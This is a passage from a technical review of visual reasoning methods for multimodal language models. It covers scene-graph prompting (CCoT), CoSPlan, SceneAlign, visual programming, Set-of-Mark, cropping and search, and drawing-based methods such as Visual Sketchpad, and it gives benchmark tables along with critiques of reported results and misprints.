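| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Direct | 68.2 | 67.0 | 47.3 | 35.0 | 17.3 |
| | Step by step | 66.7 | 66.0 | 46.6 | 35.0 | 19.8 |
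| | CCoT | 69.7 | 70.7 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 22.3 |
| Sphinx | Direct | 71.6 | 65.9 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 16.3 |
| | Step by step | 70.3 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| | CCoT | 74.2 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | Direct | 69.1 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 45.3 | 33.5 |
| | Step by step | 72.5 | 74.8 | 65.5 | 52.5 | 41.0 |
| | CCoT | 74.0 | 76.3 | 67.8 | 54.5 | 43.3 |

CCoT beat the direct answer in all 28 comparisons and the step-by-step prompt in 27, counting two measures that the table leaves out. The exception was Sphinx's Winoground image score, which was 38.5 with the step-by-step prompt and 36.3 with CCoT. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

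The scene graph's share of the gain is less clear. GPT-4V's group score on Winoground rises from 33.5 to 43.3, the largest increase of the four, but "Let's think step by step" already raises it to 41.0. The scene graph adds 2.3 points, or nine sets out of 400, and each of these scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. For Sphinx, the plain prompt adds 5.2 points and the graph adds one more. Most of InstructBLIP's gain comes from the graph, though its direct answers scored below the coin-tossing rate.

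Mitra and colleagues write that the step-by-step prompt lowers scores on several parts of the compositional benchmarks, but their table shows this only on WHOOPS!, for two models. On Winoground, the prompt never scored below a direct answer. They also highlight that GPT-4V with CCoT beat SGVL, a system trained on human-annotated scene graphs that held the previous best group score of 23.3. But GPT-4V had already beaten that score by ten points with a direct answer.

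The best evidence for the graph itself comes from the open models on the other benchmarks. On WHOOPS!, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 gained about 14 points with CCoT and lost a little with the plain prompt. LLaVA-1.5 also went from 61.6 to 75.3 on the MMBench questions about relations, the kind CCoT is meant for. On SEEDBench, which has more than 10,000 image questions, the standard errors are under half a point, so gains of 1.5 to 8.7 points are not sampling noise. However, Mitra and colleagues took the direct-answer scores from each model's own paper where they could, so the runs they compare may differ in more than the prompt. The CVPR 2024 version of the paper has the same main table.

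### Ablations, and errors in the printed tables

The ablations use LLaVA-1.5-13B on SEEDBench. The paper gives each result as an average in a table and as a change from full CCoT in the text, and the two sometimes differ.

| Version | Average in the table | Change in the text |
|---|---|---|
| CCoT, graph of up to 256 tokens | 72.1 | |
| Direct answer | 69.9 | |
| Caption instead of a graph | 70.7 | −1.4 |
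| Graph without JSON | 68.1 | −2.0 |
| Graph with box coordinates for every object | 70.5 | −1.6 |
| Graph of 128 tokens | 71.9 | −0.3 |
| Graph of 512 tokens | 71.6 | −0.5 |
| Graph of 1,024 tokens | 71.5 | −0.6 |
| Random graph from elsewhere | 66.5 | −5.6 |
| Graph, but no image in P₂ | 46.0 | −26.1 |

The averages exclude counting and reading text, two of SEEDBench's nine image categories, on the grounds that they are not visual reasoning. They are the only categories in which CCoT scored below direct answering for this model (59.3 against 61.3 for counting, 58.8 against 60.0 for text). Including them reduces CCoT's lead from 2.2 points to 1.5.

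A caption written for the same question gives 0.8 of those 2.2 points, so most of the gain seems to depend on the structure. Graph length has little effect. Including box coordinates lowers the average and leaves the score on spatial relations unchanged at 54.5, possibly because the model's coordinates are too inaccurate to help. Replacing "scene graph" in the prompt with "description" lowers the score by about two points, nearly the whole gain. Mitra and colleagues think that models have learned something about scene graphs from their training data that the term helps them use.

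Removing relationships from the scene graph lowers CCoT's score on SEEDBench by only one point. On Winoground, it shrinks CCoT's lead over the direct answer on the text score from 6.3 points to 2.25. Relationships seem to help mainly on benchmarks that test them.

The JSON result is uncertain because of a misprint. The loss without JSON is 2.0 points in the text but 4.0 in the table. The table's average must be wrong, because it is 1.8 points below the direct answer while none of the seven categories is more than 0.5 below. The random-graph row has the same error. Its average is 3.4 points below the direct answer, but no category is more than 1.7 below, so the true loss is smaller than the figure in either the table or the text.

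The rows for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smaller version of the model, contain worse errors. They give averages of 66.3 for a direct answer and 66.1 with CCoT, while the text reports a gain of 0.1. The category scores beside them are identical to InstructBLIP's in a table in the supplement, so the 66.3 is higher than all seven scores it supposedly averages, the best of which is 58.0. Mitra and colleagues conclude from these rows that CCoT works best on larger models. That may be true, but the evidence for it here is two averages with no valid breakdown.

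The paper also reports small losses on two benchmarks, 0.8 points on GQA and 0.6 on VL-Checklist. It attributes them to the models' heavy training on the image collections behind these tests, which left little to gain.

### Later tests against a direct answer

Other researchers have since run CCoT as a baseline. Three of their papers compare it with a direct answer on other models, where it does much less well than in the original paper.

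Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *COCO-Tree*, tested seven open models on Winoground and three similar benchmarks. Their direct-answer baseline asked the model whether a caption fits an image and chose the option with the higher probability of "yes". Compared with this baseline, CCoT lowered the Winoground group score by 2.75 points on two models (LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP), left it unchanged on two, and raised it by a point or less on three. Sinha and colleagues attribute the losses to inaccurate scene graphs. The two unchanged models, Qwen-7B and InternVL-8B, have identical scores with and without the graph on all nine measures of the paired benchmarks, to two decimal places. An extra prompt is unlikely to leave every score the same, so those rows may be a copying error.

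The same paper suggests another reason for the difference from the original results. LLaVA-1.5-7B got a group score of 17.5 when it had to write out its answer, and 29.25 when Sinha and colleagues used the probability of "yes" instead. That gain is larger than the gain from CCoT for any model in the original experiments. Some of CCoT's early gains may therefore have made up for a poor way of getting answers from the model.

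*Beyond Static Visual Tokens* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests CCoT on Qwen2-VL-7B as one of several baselines for its own method, which trains a model to choose image regions in sequence. CCoT scored about the same as answering directly on the reasoning benchmark M3CoT (43.3 against 43.6) and on ScienceQA (56.4 against 56.3). It scored lower than answering directly on long free-form answers, measured by word overlap with a reference (29.4 against 32.7). CCoT beat text-only chain of thought by 3.2 points on M3CoT and 5.1 on ScienceQA, but only because text-only chain of thought scored below answering directly.

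The third and largest test, from *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, has 5,095 four-option questions about what people in photographs from many cultures think, feel or intend. The models appear below in order of release, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | CCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 25.7 | 64.8 | 47.3 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 21.0 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
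| Qwen-VL-Chat | 57.5 | 42.1 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.3 | 50.8 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 71.3 | 60.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 15.8 | 41.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.9 | 39.2 (90.7) | 92.4 |
| Phi-4 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.2 | 31.9 (92.0) | 91.6 |

CCoT scored higher than direct answering on seven of the ten models and 0.4 to 1.5 points lower on the other three. However, the three largest gains were on models whose direct answers scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama's direct score of 15.8% probably reflects a failure to reply in the required format, and a longer prompt may have fixed the format without improving the model's understanding of the image. The gains of about five points on Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-Next look more like real improvements.

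The step-by-step column also needs careful reading, because the researchers stopped every reply after 256 tokens, which cut off Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL before they reached an answer. Their scores with a 1,024-token limit, shown in brackets, remove CCoT's apparent lead of 50 points or more. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also score above 90% on these questions without the image, so this test is of little use for evaluating scene graphs with the newest models.

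### When the model that misreads also writes the graph

As in the table-setting example, a model that misreads the picture will probably write the mistake into its graph, which the second prompt then gives it as context for the answer. The first prompt also includes the task, so when the task lists the options, as with the two bottle captions, the model sees both versions of the relationship before it writes the graph and can copy one as easily as read one from the picture. The method has no step for checking the finished graph against the image, though the model does see the image again in P₂.

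A graph can still be useful when the image tokens hold the right information but the model fails to use it, as happened in the counting experiments with rows of small shapes. Asking the model for subject, relation and object may then bring out information that a direct answer would have missed.

In the ablations with LLaVA-1.5, the answer seems to depend only loosely on the graph. With a random graph, the model stayed within about two points of its direct-answer score in every category. Mitra and colleagues had told it to use that graph only as a framework for reasoning, so it may have disregarded the contents. With its own graph and no image, it scored 46.0%, well above chance for four options. Without a run that has neither graph nor image, it is unclear how much of that score came from the graph and how much from the wording of the questions.

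Using graphs from a better model did not help either. When InstructBLIP received LLaVA-1.5's graphs, its average fell from 60.1 to 44.8. Mitra and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which does not fit a 15-point drop. These tables contain other errors, so the figure may not be reliable.

### CoSPlan: a graph that changes with each action

A more direct test is to give a model a perfect graph and measure the difference, as *CoSPlan* (Grover, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) does with planning puzzles. In each puzzle the model sees pictures of the starting state and the goal, along with a list of actions already taken, usually including one mistake. It has to find the mistake (error detection) and choose the right remaining steps from five options (step completion). The tasks are walking through a maze, rearranging stacked blocks, restoring a shuffled photograph and tidying real objects.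 One wrong option reaches the goal picture without undoing the mistake, so matching the end state is not enough to answer correctly.

A CCoT-style static method has the model write one graph for the start and one for the goal. This usually raised step completion by a few points over a text-only chain of thought, but in error detection it lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on two of three tasks. On the tidying task, GPT-5.1 fell from 54.9% to 46.3%, a drop of about 30 of the task's 350 puzzles.

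Two graphs leave out everything that happens in between. Grover and colleagues therefore had the model update the graph after each action:

1. The model writes a graph of the starting picture and a graph of the goal picture.
2. For each action already taken, it rewrites the starting graph to show the result. Moving block 4 to the first column, for instance, changes the entry for block 4's position.
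3. For each of the five options, it carries on from there and applies the option's steps one at a time.
4. It rates from 0 to 100 how well each final graph matches the goal graph, and the highest rating decides the answer.

This requires many model calls. In the block task, an average puzzle has two past actions and 3.8 remaining steps, which makes 2 + 5 × 3.8 = 21 updates, each a separate call. The updates raised GPT-4o's step completion from 46.1% to 56.1% on the maze and from 54.3% to 55.3% on the blocks, and raised its error detection on all three tasks by 5.8 to 13.2 points.

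Grover and colleagues then ran the updating method with three kinds of graph: the model's own, a copy with deliberately altered positions, and the true graph, which they could extract for the synthetic puzzles. The figures are step completion percentages.

| Model and task | Disturbed graph | Model's own graph | True graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLM 2, maze | 41.3 | 43.2 | 59.0 |
| InternVLM 2, blocks | 25.4 | 29.2 | 34.1 |
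| Qwen3-VL, maze | 43.6 | 44.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, blocks | 28.7 | 29.5 | 35.6 |

In all four rows, the model's score with its own graph is closer to its score with the disturbed graph than to its score with the true one. For Qwen3-VL, the scores with its own graph and the disturbed one differ by a point or less. This is good evidence that, at least for these two models, misreading the picture severely limits how much the graph can help. Even with correct graphs, however, the models fall short of people, who complete 95.7% of the mazes and 81.8% of the block puzzles, so the models must also make mistakes when they update a correct graph or compare it with the goal.

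The graphs were more useful on puzzles without a sequence of actions. On a separate set of questions about maps, mazes and grids, a static graph outscored text-only chain of thought for all three models on all three question types, by 0.1 to 11.9 points. Grover and colleagues give no direct-answer scores for that comparison.

### SceneAlign: wrong graphs as training material

One way round the weakness is to have a stronger model write the graphs and to use them in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, did this with GPT-4o and the photographs and questions of A-OKVQA. GPT-4o writes a scene graph for each question, and the model in training writes a chain of thought that follows it. A program then damages the part of the graph that the chain relies on, in one of four ways:

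- Swap exchanges subject and object, so "bottle in water" becomes "water in bottle".
- Replace puts another element of the same scene in place of an important one.
- Shorten deletes an important element.
- Overthink adds an irrelevant one.

The model writes a new chain from each damaged graph. Because the graph is coherent, the chain reads well, but it contains a specific error about the picture. Wang and colleagues keep only damaged graphs that are neither too close to the original nor too far from it. They measure this by the overlap

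J = |U ∩ U⁺| / |U ∪ U⁺|

where U⁺ is the set of attributes and subject–object pairs in the original graph and U is the same set for the damaged one. They keep values between 0.3 and 0.7 and pick three varied chains per question.

Training uses direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one text over another. For a good chain c⁺ and a bad chain c⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(c⁺) − log π(c⁻) − ( log π₀(c⁺) − log π₀(c⁻) ) ] )

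π(c) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to chain c, π₀(c) is the probability from a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the good chain more strongly than the reference model does.

Wang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks. The gains are largest on HallusionBench, which tests whether models invent things about images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 34.3% to 58.3%, but it reached 53.3% after training on the good chains alone, so the damaged graphs account for five of the 24 points. On the other four models, they account for 2.5 to 7.5 points. With damaged graphs, LLaVA-Next-8B scored 46.9%, against 41.6% and 41.9% with two earlier methods that make bad chains by altering text or answers.

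Leaving out any one of the four kinds of damage lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on HallusionBench by at most about a point, so no single kind is essential. On other benchmarks, the gains over the untrained models are mostly one to three points, and InternVL3-8B scored slightly lower on two. All these scores are for final answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the models' chains agree better with the picture.

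On GQA, the training changed scores by between −0.4 and +0.6 points. CCoT had brought no gain there either, even though GQA's questions were generated from scene graphs, which should favour a method built on them.

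## Marks, crops, programs and simple drawings, 2022 to 2024

With CCoT, the model writes its scene graph from the same image tokens it uses to answer. Between late 2022 and mid-2024, several groups tried to give models more visual information. Some had a language model write a program that calls vision models that each do one task, such as finding objects. Others gave the multimodal model a new image, either the original with numbers printed on it, an enlarged part of the original, or a drawing.

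These methods differ in whether the model chooses the operation, such as where to crop or what to draw, and whether it sees the result before it answers. The model has to choose the operation to get the detail it needs, and it has to see the result to detect an operation that went wrong.

| Method | Operation | Who chooses it | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg, Nov 2022 | Program of vision tools | Language model, before anything runs | Nothing |
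| ViperGPT, Mar 2023 | Python program | Language model, before anything runs | Nothing |
| Set-of-Mark, Oct 2023 | Numbers on image regions | Nobody; a fixed procedure marks every region | The marked image |
| SEAL, Dec 2023 | Search for small objects | Model names the objects; the search is fixed | Crops of the objects |
| Visual CoT, Mar 2024 | One crop | Model picks the place | The crop |
| Visualization-of-Thought, Apr 2024 | Grid in text characters | The prompt requires a grid; the model fills it in | Its own text |
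| Image-of-Thought, May 2024 | Zooming, detection, segmentation and others | Model, before it sees any result | All the resulting images together |
| Whiteboard-of-Thought, June 2024 | Plot made by code | The prompt requires a plot; the model designs it | The finished picture |

The scores in this section come from models of that period and are not a guide to current ones.

### Programs written without seeing the image

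*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, a system in which GPT-3 writes a short program for each question. The prompt contains example questions with hand-written programs, followed by the new question. Each line of a program calls one of 20 modules and stores the output for later lines. Some modules are vision models, such as OWL-ViT, which finds objects that match a description, and ViLT, which answers questions about images. Others crop, count or do arithmetic.

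One question is whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets. The program finds those people, crops the part of the image to their left, and uses ViLT to check whether the crop contains a small truck, which is a much simpler question than the original.

On a sample of at most about 2,000 questions from GQA, ViLT alone scored 47.8%. VisProg scored 48.2% with 24 randomly chosen examples, 50.0% with 20 hand-picked ones, and 50.5% when a vote across five runs with different examples decided each answer. Most of the 2.7-point gain over ViLT thus came from the choice and number of examples. On NLVRv2, where the task is to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true, VisProg scored 62.4% without any training on pairs of images, while a version of ViLT trained on the benchmark scored 76.3%.

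The main limit is that GPT-3 plans without seeing the image. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 GQA results and found that incorrect programs were the largest source of error, affecting 16% of the results. VisProg records every intermediate result, so a person can do the checking that GPT-3 cannot. In a task of tagging people and objects, the researchers read these records and reworded the instructions, which raised the score from 63.7 to 75.7. They measured the gain on the same instructions they had reworded, so it would probably be smaller on new ones.

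ViperGPT, from Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaces VisProg's restricted programs with ordinary Python. OpenAI's code-writing model Codex receives a description of the available functions, with examples, and the question. For the table laid for five, it might write something like this:

```
def answer(image):
    for setting in image.find("place setting"):
        if not setting.exists("fork"):
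            return "no"
    return "yes"
```

Both functions call GLIP, an object detector, and Python does the rest. If GLIP misses the fifth place setting because of the jug, the program checks four settings and returns "yes". Codex cannot catch the error because its work ended before the program ran.

ViperGPT outperformed its own component models. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a system can find the object a phrase describes, it scored 72.0%, against 55.0% for GLIP alone. On GQA it scored 48.1%, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model it used for simple visual questions. Systems trained on these benchmarks scored much higher, up to 94.0% on RefCOCO and 72.1% on GQA. On OK-VQA, ViperGPT beat BLIP-2 by six points. One OK-VQA question asks what the real version of a pictured toy does in winter, and the best single model answered "ski". ViperGPT identified the toy as a bear and then queried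 GPT-3 about what bears do in winter.

Surís and colleagues describe the intermediate values as a "fully faithful interpretation" of the answer. This is largely right in the sense that Python computes the answer from those values, but the values can still be false, as with the missed place setting. In an early intervention experiment, they replaced one function at a time with a version that gives no information, such as a detector that always returns the whole image. On RefCOCO, disabling vision functions and disabling Python's own functions reduced performance by a similar amount.

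Newer work still builds on VisProg. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs and trains the vision models they call.

### Numbers on the image

In Set-of-Mark prompting, by contrast, the model does not choose the marks but does receive the marked image. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, observed that GPT-4V was poor at giving the coordinates of objects, so they let it refer to objects by number instead.

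A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. A program then prints a number on each, starting with the smallest. It places the number at the point farthest from the region's edges and avoids areas that belong to smaller regions, so the numbers rarely overlap. GPT-4V receives the marked image and can answer, for example, that the lamp is number 12. Because the program has the outline of region 12, the answer also gives the lamp's exact location.

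On 177 phrases from RefCOCOg, a benchmark similar to RefCOCO, GPT-4V located 25.7% of the objects when it had to write coordinates and 86.4% when it could give the number of a marked region. The standard error of the second score is about 2.6 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the marks make the task easier, since GPT-4V only has to choose among regions that another model has already outlined. With marks, GPT-4V roughly matched Grounding DINO, a specialist detector that scored 86.1% on the full benchmark.

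The segmentation model also limits performance. Replacing its outlines with human-drawn ones raised a related overlap score from 75.6 to 90.1. The tests used only about 100 images per task because GPT-4V had no API yet and the researchers had to enter every image in ChatGPT by hand.

The method's main limit in 2023 was that it worked only with GPT-4V. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the numbers. GPT-4V sometimes misread them too. For example, when asked which number marked a person, it gave the number on the person's backpack. Numbers are also poor marks for a picture that already contains many, such as a page of arithmetic.

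### Searching for a small target

Printing a number on a small object does not make the object clearer. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) addressed this problem with a system called SEAL. SEAL's encoder shrinks every image to 224×224 pixels, and the test photographs average 2246×1582, so an object 100 pixels wide would end up about 10 pixels wide.

SEAL combines a multimodal model with a separate search model, and works as follows:

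1. The multimodal model looks at the whole image and the question. If it lacks information, it lists the objects it needs to see.
2. The search model tries to locate the first object in the whole image.
3. If its confidence is low, it produces a heat map of places where the object might be. If the map shows nothing clear, it names a likely location from general knowledge and maps that instead.
4. A program splits the image into quarters, or into halves if the image is very long or tall, and the search model tries the most promising part first. The splitting continues until the object turns up or the pieces become too small.
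5. SEAL stores a crop of each object, with its coordinates, alongside the question and the whole image. The multimodal model answers from this collection.

The multimodal model chooses what to search for and sees what the search finds, but search is the only operation it can choose.

To test SEAL, Wu and Xie built V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. SEAL scored 75.4%, GPT-4V 55.0% and people 99.0%, compared with 36.0% for random guessing. VisProg, which calls vision tools, scored 41.4%, so the tools helped little when they could not pick out the object. The comparison with GPT-4V is loose because GPT-4V had to state its answer in a chat window, while the open models were scored on the option they gave the highest probability.

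In the ablations, the same model, trained on the same data but without search, scored 45.0%. Crops from a standard object detector, run once on the image, raised this to between 62.3% and 62.8%. The full search reached 75.4%. More than half of the 30-point gain came from adding crops, and about 13 points came from using the full search instead of the detector. With 191 questions, the standard error is about three points.

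SEAL took six seconds on average to search for each object. Its main limit is that it was trained on common objects in natural photographs. On MM-Vet, a broad benchmark, some questions triggered searches for items in diagrams. These searches often failed, and the score fell by 2.7 points.

### Predicting a box and looking again

Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, trained a multimodal model to find the relevant part of an image itself, without a separate search model. The training data has 438,000 question-answer pairs, each with a box around the part of the image that matters. The model predicts this box, a program crops a square around it, and the model answers from the image tokens of both the whole picture and the crop. This happens only if the user adds a sentence to the question asking for the box.

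Shao and colleagues tested the model on 12 datasets and had ChatGPT grade each answer from 0 to 1. They also replaced the predicted box with other boxes.

| Crop shown with the whole image | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.443 |
| Random place | 0.453 |
| Centre of the image | 0.490 |
| Box predicted by the model | 0.550 |
| Annotated box | 0.752 |

A random crop was hardly better than no crop, so the gain depends on where the crop is, not simply on having more image tokens. The model's main limit is that it often picks the wrong place. Only 37% of its boxes overlapped the annotated ones by at least half of their combined area.

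The score for annotated boxes probably overstates what better boxes could achieve. For questions about documents, the researchers made the boxes by running text recognition and selecting the words that matched the answer, so an annotated crop nearly gives the answer away. On one document dataset, annotated crops raised the score from 0.170 to 0.774. On photographs of birds, however, random crops scored 0.683 and annotated ones 0.577, the opposite of what the method would lead one to expect.

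Cropping was an efficient way to get more detail. The model did better with a crop at a resolution of 224×224 than without one at 448×448, using half as many image tokens. The gains were usually larger when the relevant area was small, as one would expect if much of the benefit comes from resolution.

A single crop works poorly for a question about two distant objects, so *Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026) introduced a dataset in which some questions have several boxes, with accompanying descriptions. From 2025, other researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to crop.

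### Grids drawn in text

The remaining methods have the model draw. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) has it draw with text characters. The paper's method, Visualization-of-Thought, adds one sentence to the prompt: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." GPT-4 then alternates between a sentence of reasoning and a small grid of symbols that shows, for instance, how far along a map it has moved. It reads the grid back as text and gets no image tokens, so the grid is not strictly an intermediate image.

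There were four tasks. In the tiling task, the model chose the orientation of a piece to fill a rectangle. Two tasks used grid maps, and the model had to give the next step in one and the whole route in the other. In the fourth, it had to say what lay at the end of a walk on a map described in words. GPT-4V received the visual puzzles as pictures. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and prompt | Tiling | Next step | Whole route | Described map |
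|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 54.2 | 48.6 | 9.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step, no drawing allowed | 47.0 | 48.5 | 10.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4V with a picture, step by step | 49.6 | 46.6 | 5.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4, drawing after each step | 63.9 | 55.3 | 14.7 | 59.0 |

Drawing gave the best score on every task, though the five-point lead over the step-by-step prompt on described maps could be chance. GPT-4 often drew grids without being told to, which may be why forbidding them lowered scores so much on two of the tasks. The absolute scores were low, and guessing would score 50% on the tiling puzzles because they offer two options.

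Only 24% of the final grids in the tiling task and 26% of those in the map tasks were accurate. GPT-4 answered 77% of the tiling puzzles correctly when the grid was accurate and, if those rates cover all the puzzles, about 60% when it was not. Correct answers were thus more common with accurate grids, but this does not prove that the answer depends on the grid, because easy puzzles would produce both.

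Drawing did not help GPT-4 on a ring of 12 places, where it can add and subtract the moves instead. It scored 52.5% with the step-by-step prompt and 49.5% with drawing, a difference within chance on 200 questions. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, a successor from 2025, the model generates images instead of text grids.

### Choosing among several image operations

*Image-of-Thought Prompting for Visual Reasoning Refinement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a wider choice of image operations. The model breaks the question into smaller goals and picks an operation for each. It can detect or outline objects, zoom in, divide the image into quadrants or change its colours. A program carries out the operations, and each result forms a "visual rationale" that the method pairs with a written one. The model then receives the question and all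 the pairs, and gives its final answer.

Image-of-Thought prompting raised the MMBench score of OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) from 86.2% to 87.6%, and that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 71.0% to 79.6%. The baseline was each model's ordinary answer. The prompt also asks the model to think step by step, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the images from that of the written steps.

The method is limited because the model sees the images only after it has chosen every operation. In the published algorithm, it also writes each textual rationale from the goal alone, without the image meant to support it. If a detector outlines the wrong object, the model can identify the error at the end but cannot try again. Visual Sketchpad, from the following month, lets the model see each result before choosing the next operation. The paper compares it directly with Set-of-Mark and VisProg.

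### Pictures drawn by code

*Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) applies drawing to questions that contain no image. Asked which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching its right side and going down, GPT-4o answered "b" when it reasoned in words. With Whiteboard-of-Thought, it writes code for Matplotlib or Turtle, two Python drawing libraries, and a program runs the code and returns the picture. GPT-4o then reads the letter from the picture, which shows a "q". The prompt fixes the library, but the model decides what to draw.

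The first tests used ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. GPT-4o recognised 21.6% of handwritten digits in this form with a text-only chain of thought and 66.0% with a drawing. The scores were 1.1% and 73.8% on Japanese characters, and 27.2% and 66.4% on English words.

The English words came in five styles. Three of them can be read only by seeing the shapes of the letters, and text-only reasoning got every word in these styles wrong, while drawing got 92.1%, 78.0% and 11.8% right. A fourth style spells out the word among other characters. There, text-only reasoning got every word right and drawing got 42.1%.

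Menon and colleagues also tried a fixed procedure that turned the typed characters into an image. With it, GPT-4o scored 22.0% on the words, below the text-only baseline. This is the clearest evidence in this group of methods that it can matter whether the model chooses the operation, because GPT-4o saw an image either way and scored three times as high when it decided how to draw it.

The second set of tests asked where a series of moves would lead on maps of different shapes. The scores are percentages.

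| Method | Circle | Hexagon | Triangle | Square | Rhombus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14 | 3 | 16 | 68 | 63 | 33 |
| Text-only chain of thought | 25 | 8 | 26 | 98 | 51 | 42 |
| Whiteboard-of-Thought | 41 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 52 | 52 |

Drawing cut accuracy on square grids from 98% to 50%, a loss that is not visible in the average. A position on a square grid is easy to track as a pair of coordinates, so GPT-4o did not need a picture, and using one added chances to make mistakes.

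Most of the remaining errors on the digits came from misreading the finished picture. Even when GPT-4o received the original images of the digits, it recognised only 80.8%, so better drawings alone could not have raised its score much above that. Models have since become better at reading images, but drawing is still not the better choice for every problem. *CoVA-SFT* (2026) trained models to mix text and drawings on problems stated in text. These models scored on average more than twice as high as other methods that mix the two, but lower than strong text-only chains of thought.

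## Visual Sketchpad: drawing by writing code, 2024

*Visual SKETCHPAD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, June 2024) gives multimodal models a set of drawing tools that they control by writing Python code. The model receives each picture as new image tokens and then decides whether to draw more or to answer. Neither Image-of-Thought nor Whiteboard-of-Thought lets the model look at its drawing and draw again. The model needs no extra training, and it can also draw for problems that come without a picture, such as a function given as a formula.

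### Thought, action and observation

Each round has three steps. In the thought, the model writes in words what it plans to do next. In the action, it writes a block of Python, which a program outside the model runs. The observation is what comes back: any text that the code prints, and any picture that the code passes to a special display function. All three then join the context for the next round:

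cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, pₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here cₜ is the context at round t, pₜ is the thought, aₜ is the action and oₜ₊₁ is the observation. The context starts with only the question and its images, and nothing is removed from it. The model can therefore compare a new drawing with earlier ones, but the prompt gets longer with every round. The loop ends when the model writes an answer followed by TERMINATE. ReAct, an earlier method for language models that use tools, has much the same loop, but with text observations.

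The prompt describes each function that the model may call and shows how to use it. The tools depend on the task.

| Tool | Built on | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting | matplotlib | Curves of functions, redrawn geometry diagrams |
| Graph drawing | networkx | Points and links, from a table of numbers |
| Chess board | A Python chess library | The board, from a line of notation |
| Detection | Grounding DINO | Numbered boxes on the image, plus their coordinates as text |
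| Segmentation | Segment Anything, Semantic-SAM | Coloured, numbered regions, as in Set-of-Mark |
| Depth | Depth Anything | A heat map in which warmer colours are nearer |
| Sliding-window search | Grounding DINO | Enlarged patches that may contain the object |
| Zoom and overlay | Ordinary image code | A crop, or one image laid transparently over another |

The sliding window covers a third of the image's width and height and moves by two ninths at a time, so it takes four positions in each direction, or 16 in all.

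The paper shows a complete run on a photograph with two small balloons. The question is whether the red one is above or below the white one.

1. The model calls the detector for "red balloon" and "white balloon". The detector marks nothing.
2. The model sees the unmarked picture and calls the sliding-window search instead, which returns several enlarged patches.
3. Two of the patches show both balloons, with the red one lower, and the model answers "below".

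A VisProg program would have carried on with the empty result from step 1.

### An auxiliary line for angle EIC

For geometry problems, the model receives the diagram in two forms: a picture, and the matplotlib code that draws it. In the paper's worked example, the task is to find the angle EIC. The model's thought is to draw an auxiliary line IX, parallel to the line BD. Its action adds the line to the code, in something like this way:

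```
dx, dy = D[0] - B[0], D[1] - B[1]
X = (I[0] + dx, I[1] + dy)
plt.plot([I[0], X[0]], [I[1], X[1]], "r--")
plt.text(X[0], X[1], "X")
```

The program runs the changed code, and the model gets back the same diagram with a dashed line from I to X.

The line IX helps because a line that crosses two parallel lines makes equal alternate angles with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IE meets BD at 40° and IC meets another line parallel to BD at 65°. IX is parallel to both, so angle EIX is 40° and angle XIC is 65°. If IX runs between IE and IC, angle EIC is 40° + 65° = 105°. Before the model drew IX, neither known angle had its corner at I, so they could not be added directly to find angle EIC.

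*Interactive Sketchpad* (2025), a paper on a tutoring system, includes a geometry prompt adapted from Visual Sketchpad's. One of the prompt's ready-made functions takes a point A and a line BC and returns the exact point where a perpendicular from A meets the line, so the model does not have to judge the position by eye.

### Results on 14 tasks

Hu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with and without Sketchpad on 14 tasks, seven of them mathematical. One of the seven uses geometry problems from Geometry3K, and the other six come from *IsoBench* (2024). Three of those six concern graphs (points joined by links): whether a path connects two points (connectivity), whether two graphs have the same structure (isomorphism), and how much can flow from one point to another when each link has a limited capacity (maximum flow). Two concern functions. In the last, the model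 has to say who won a chess game from the final position.

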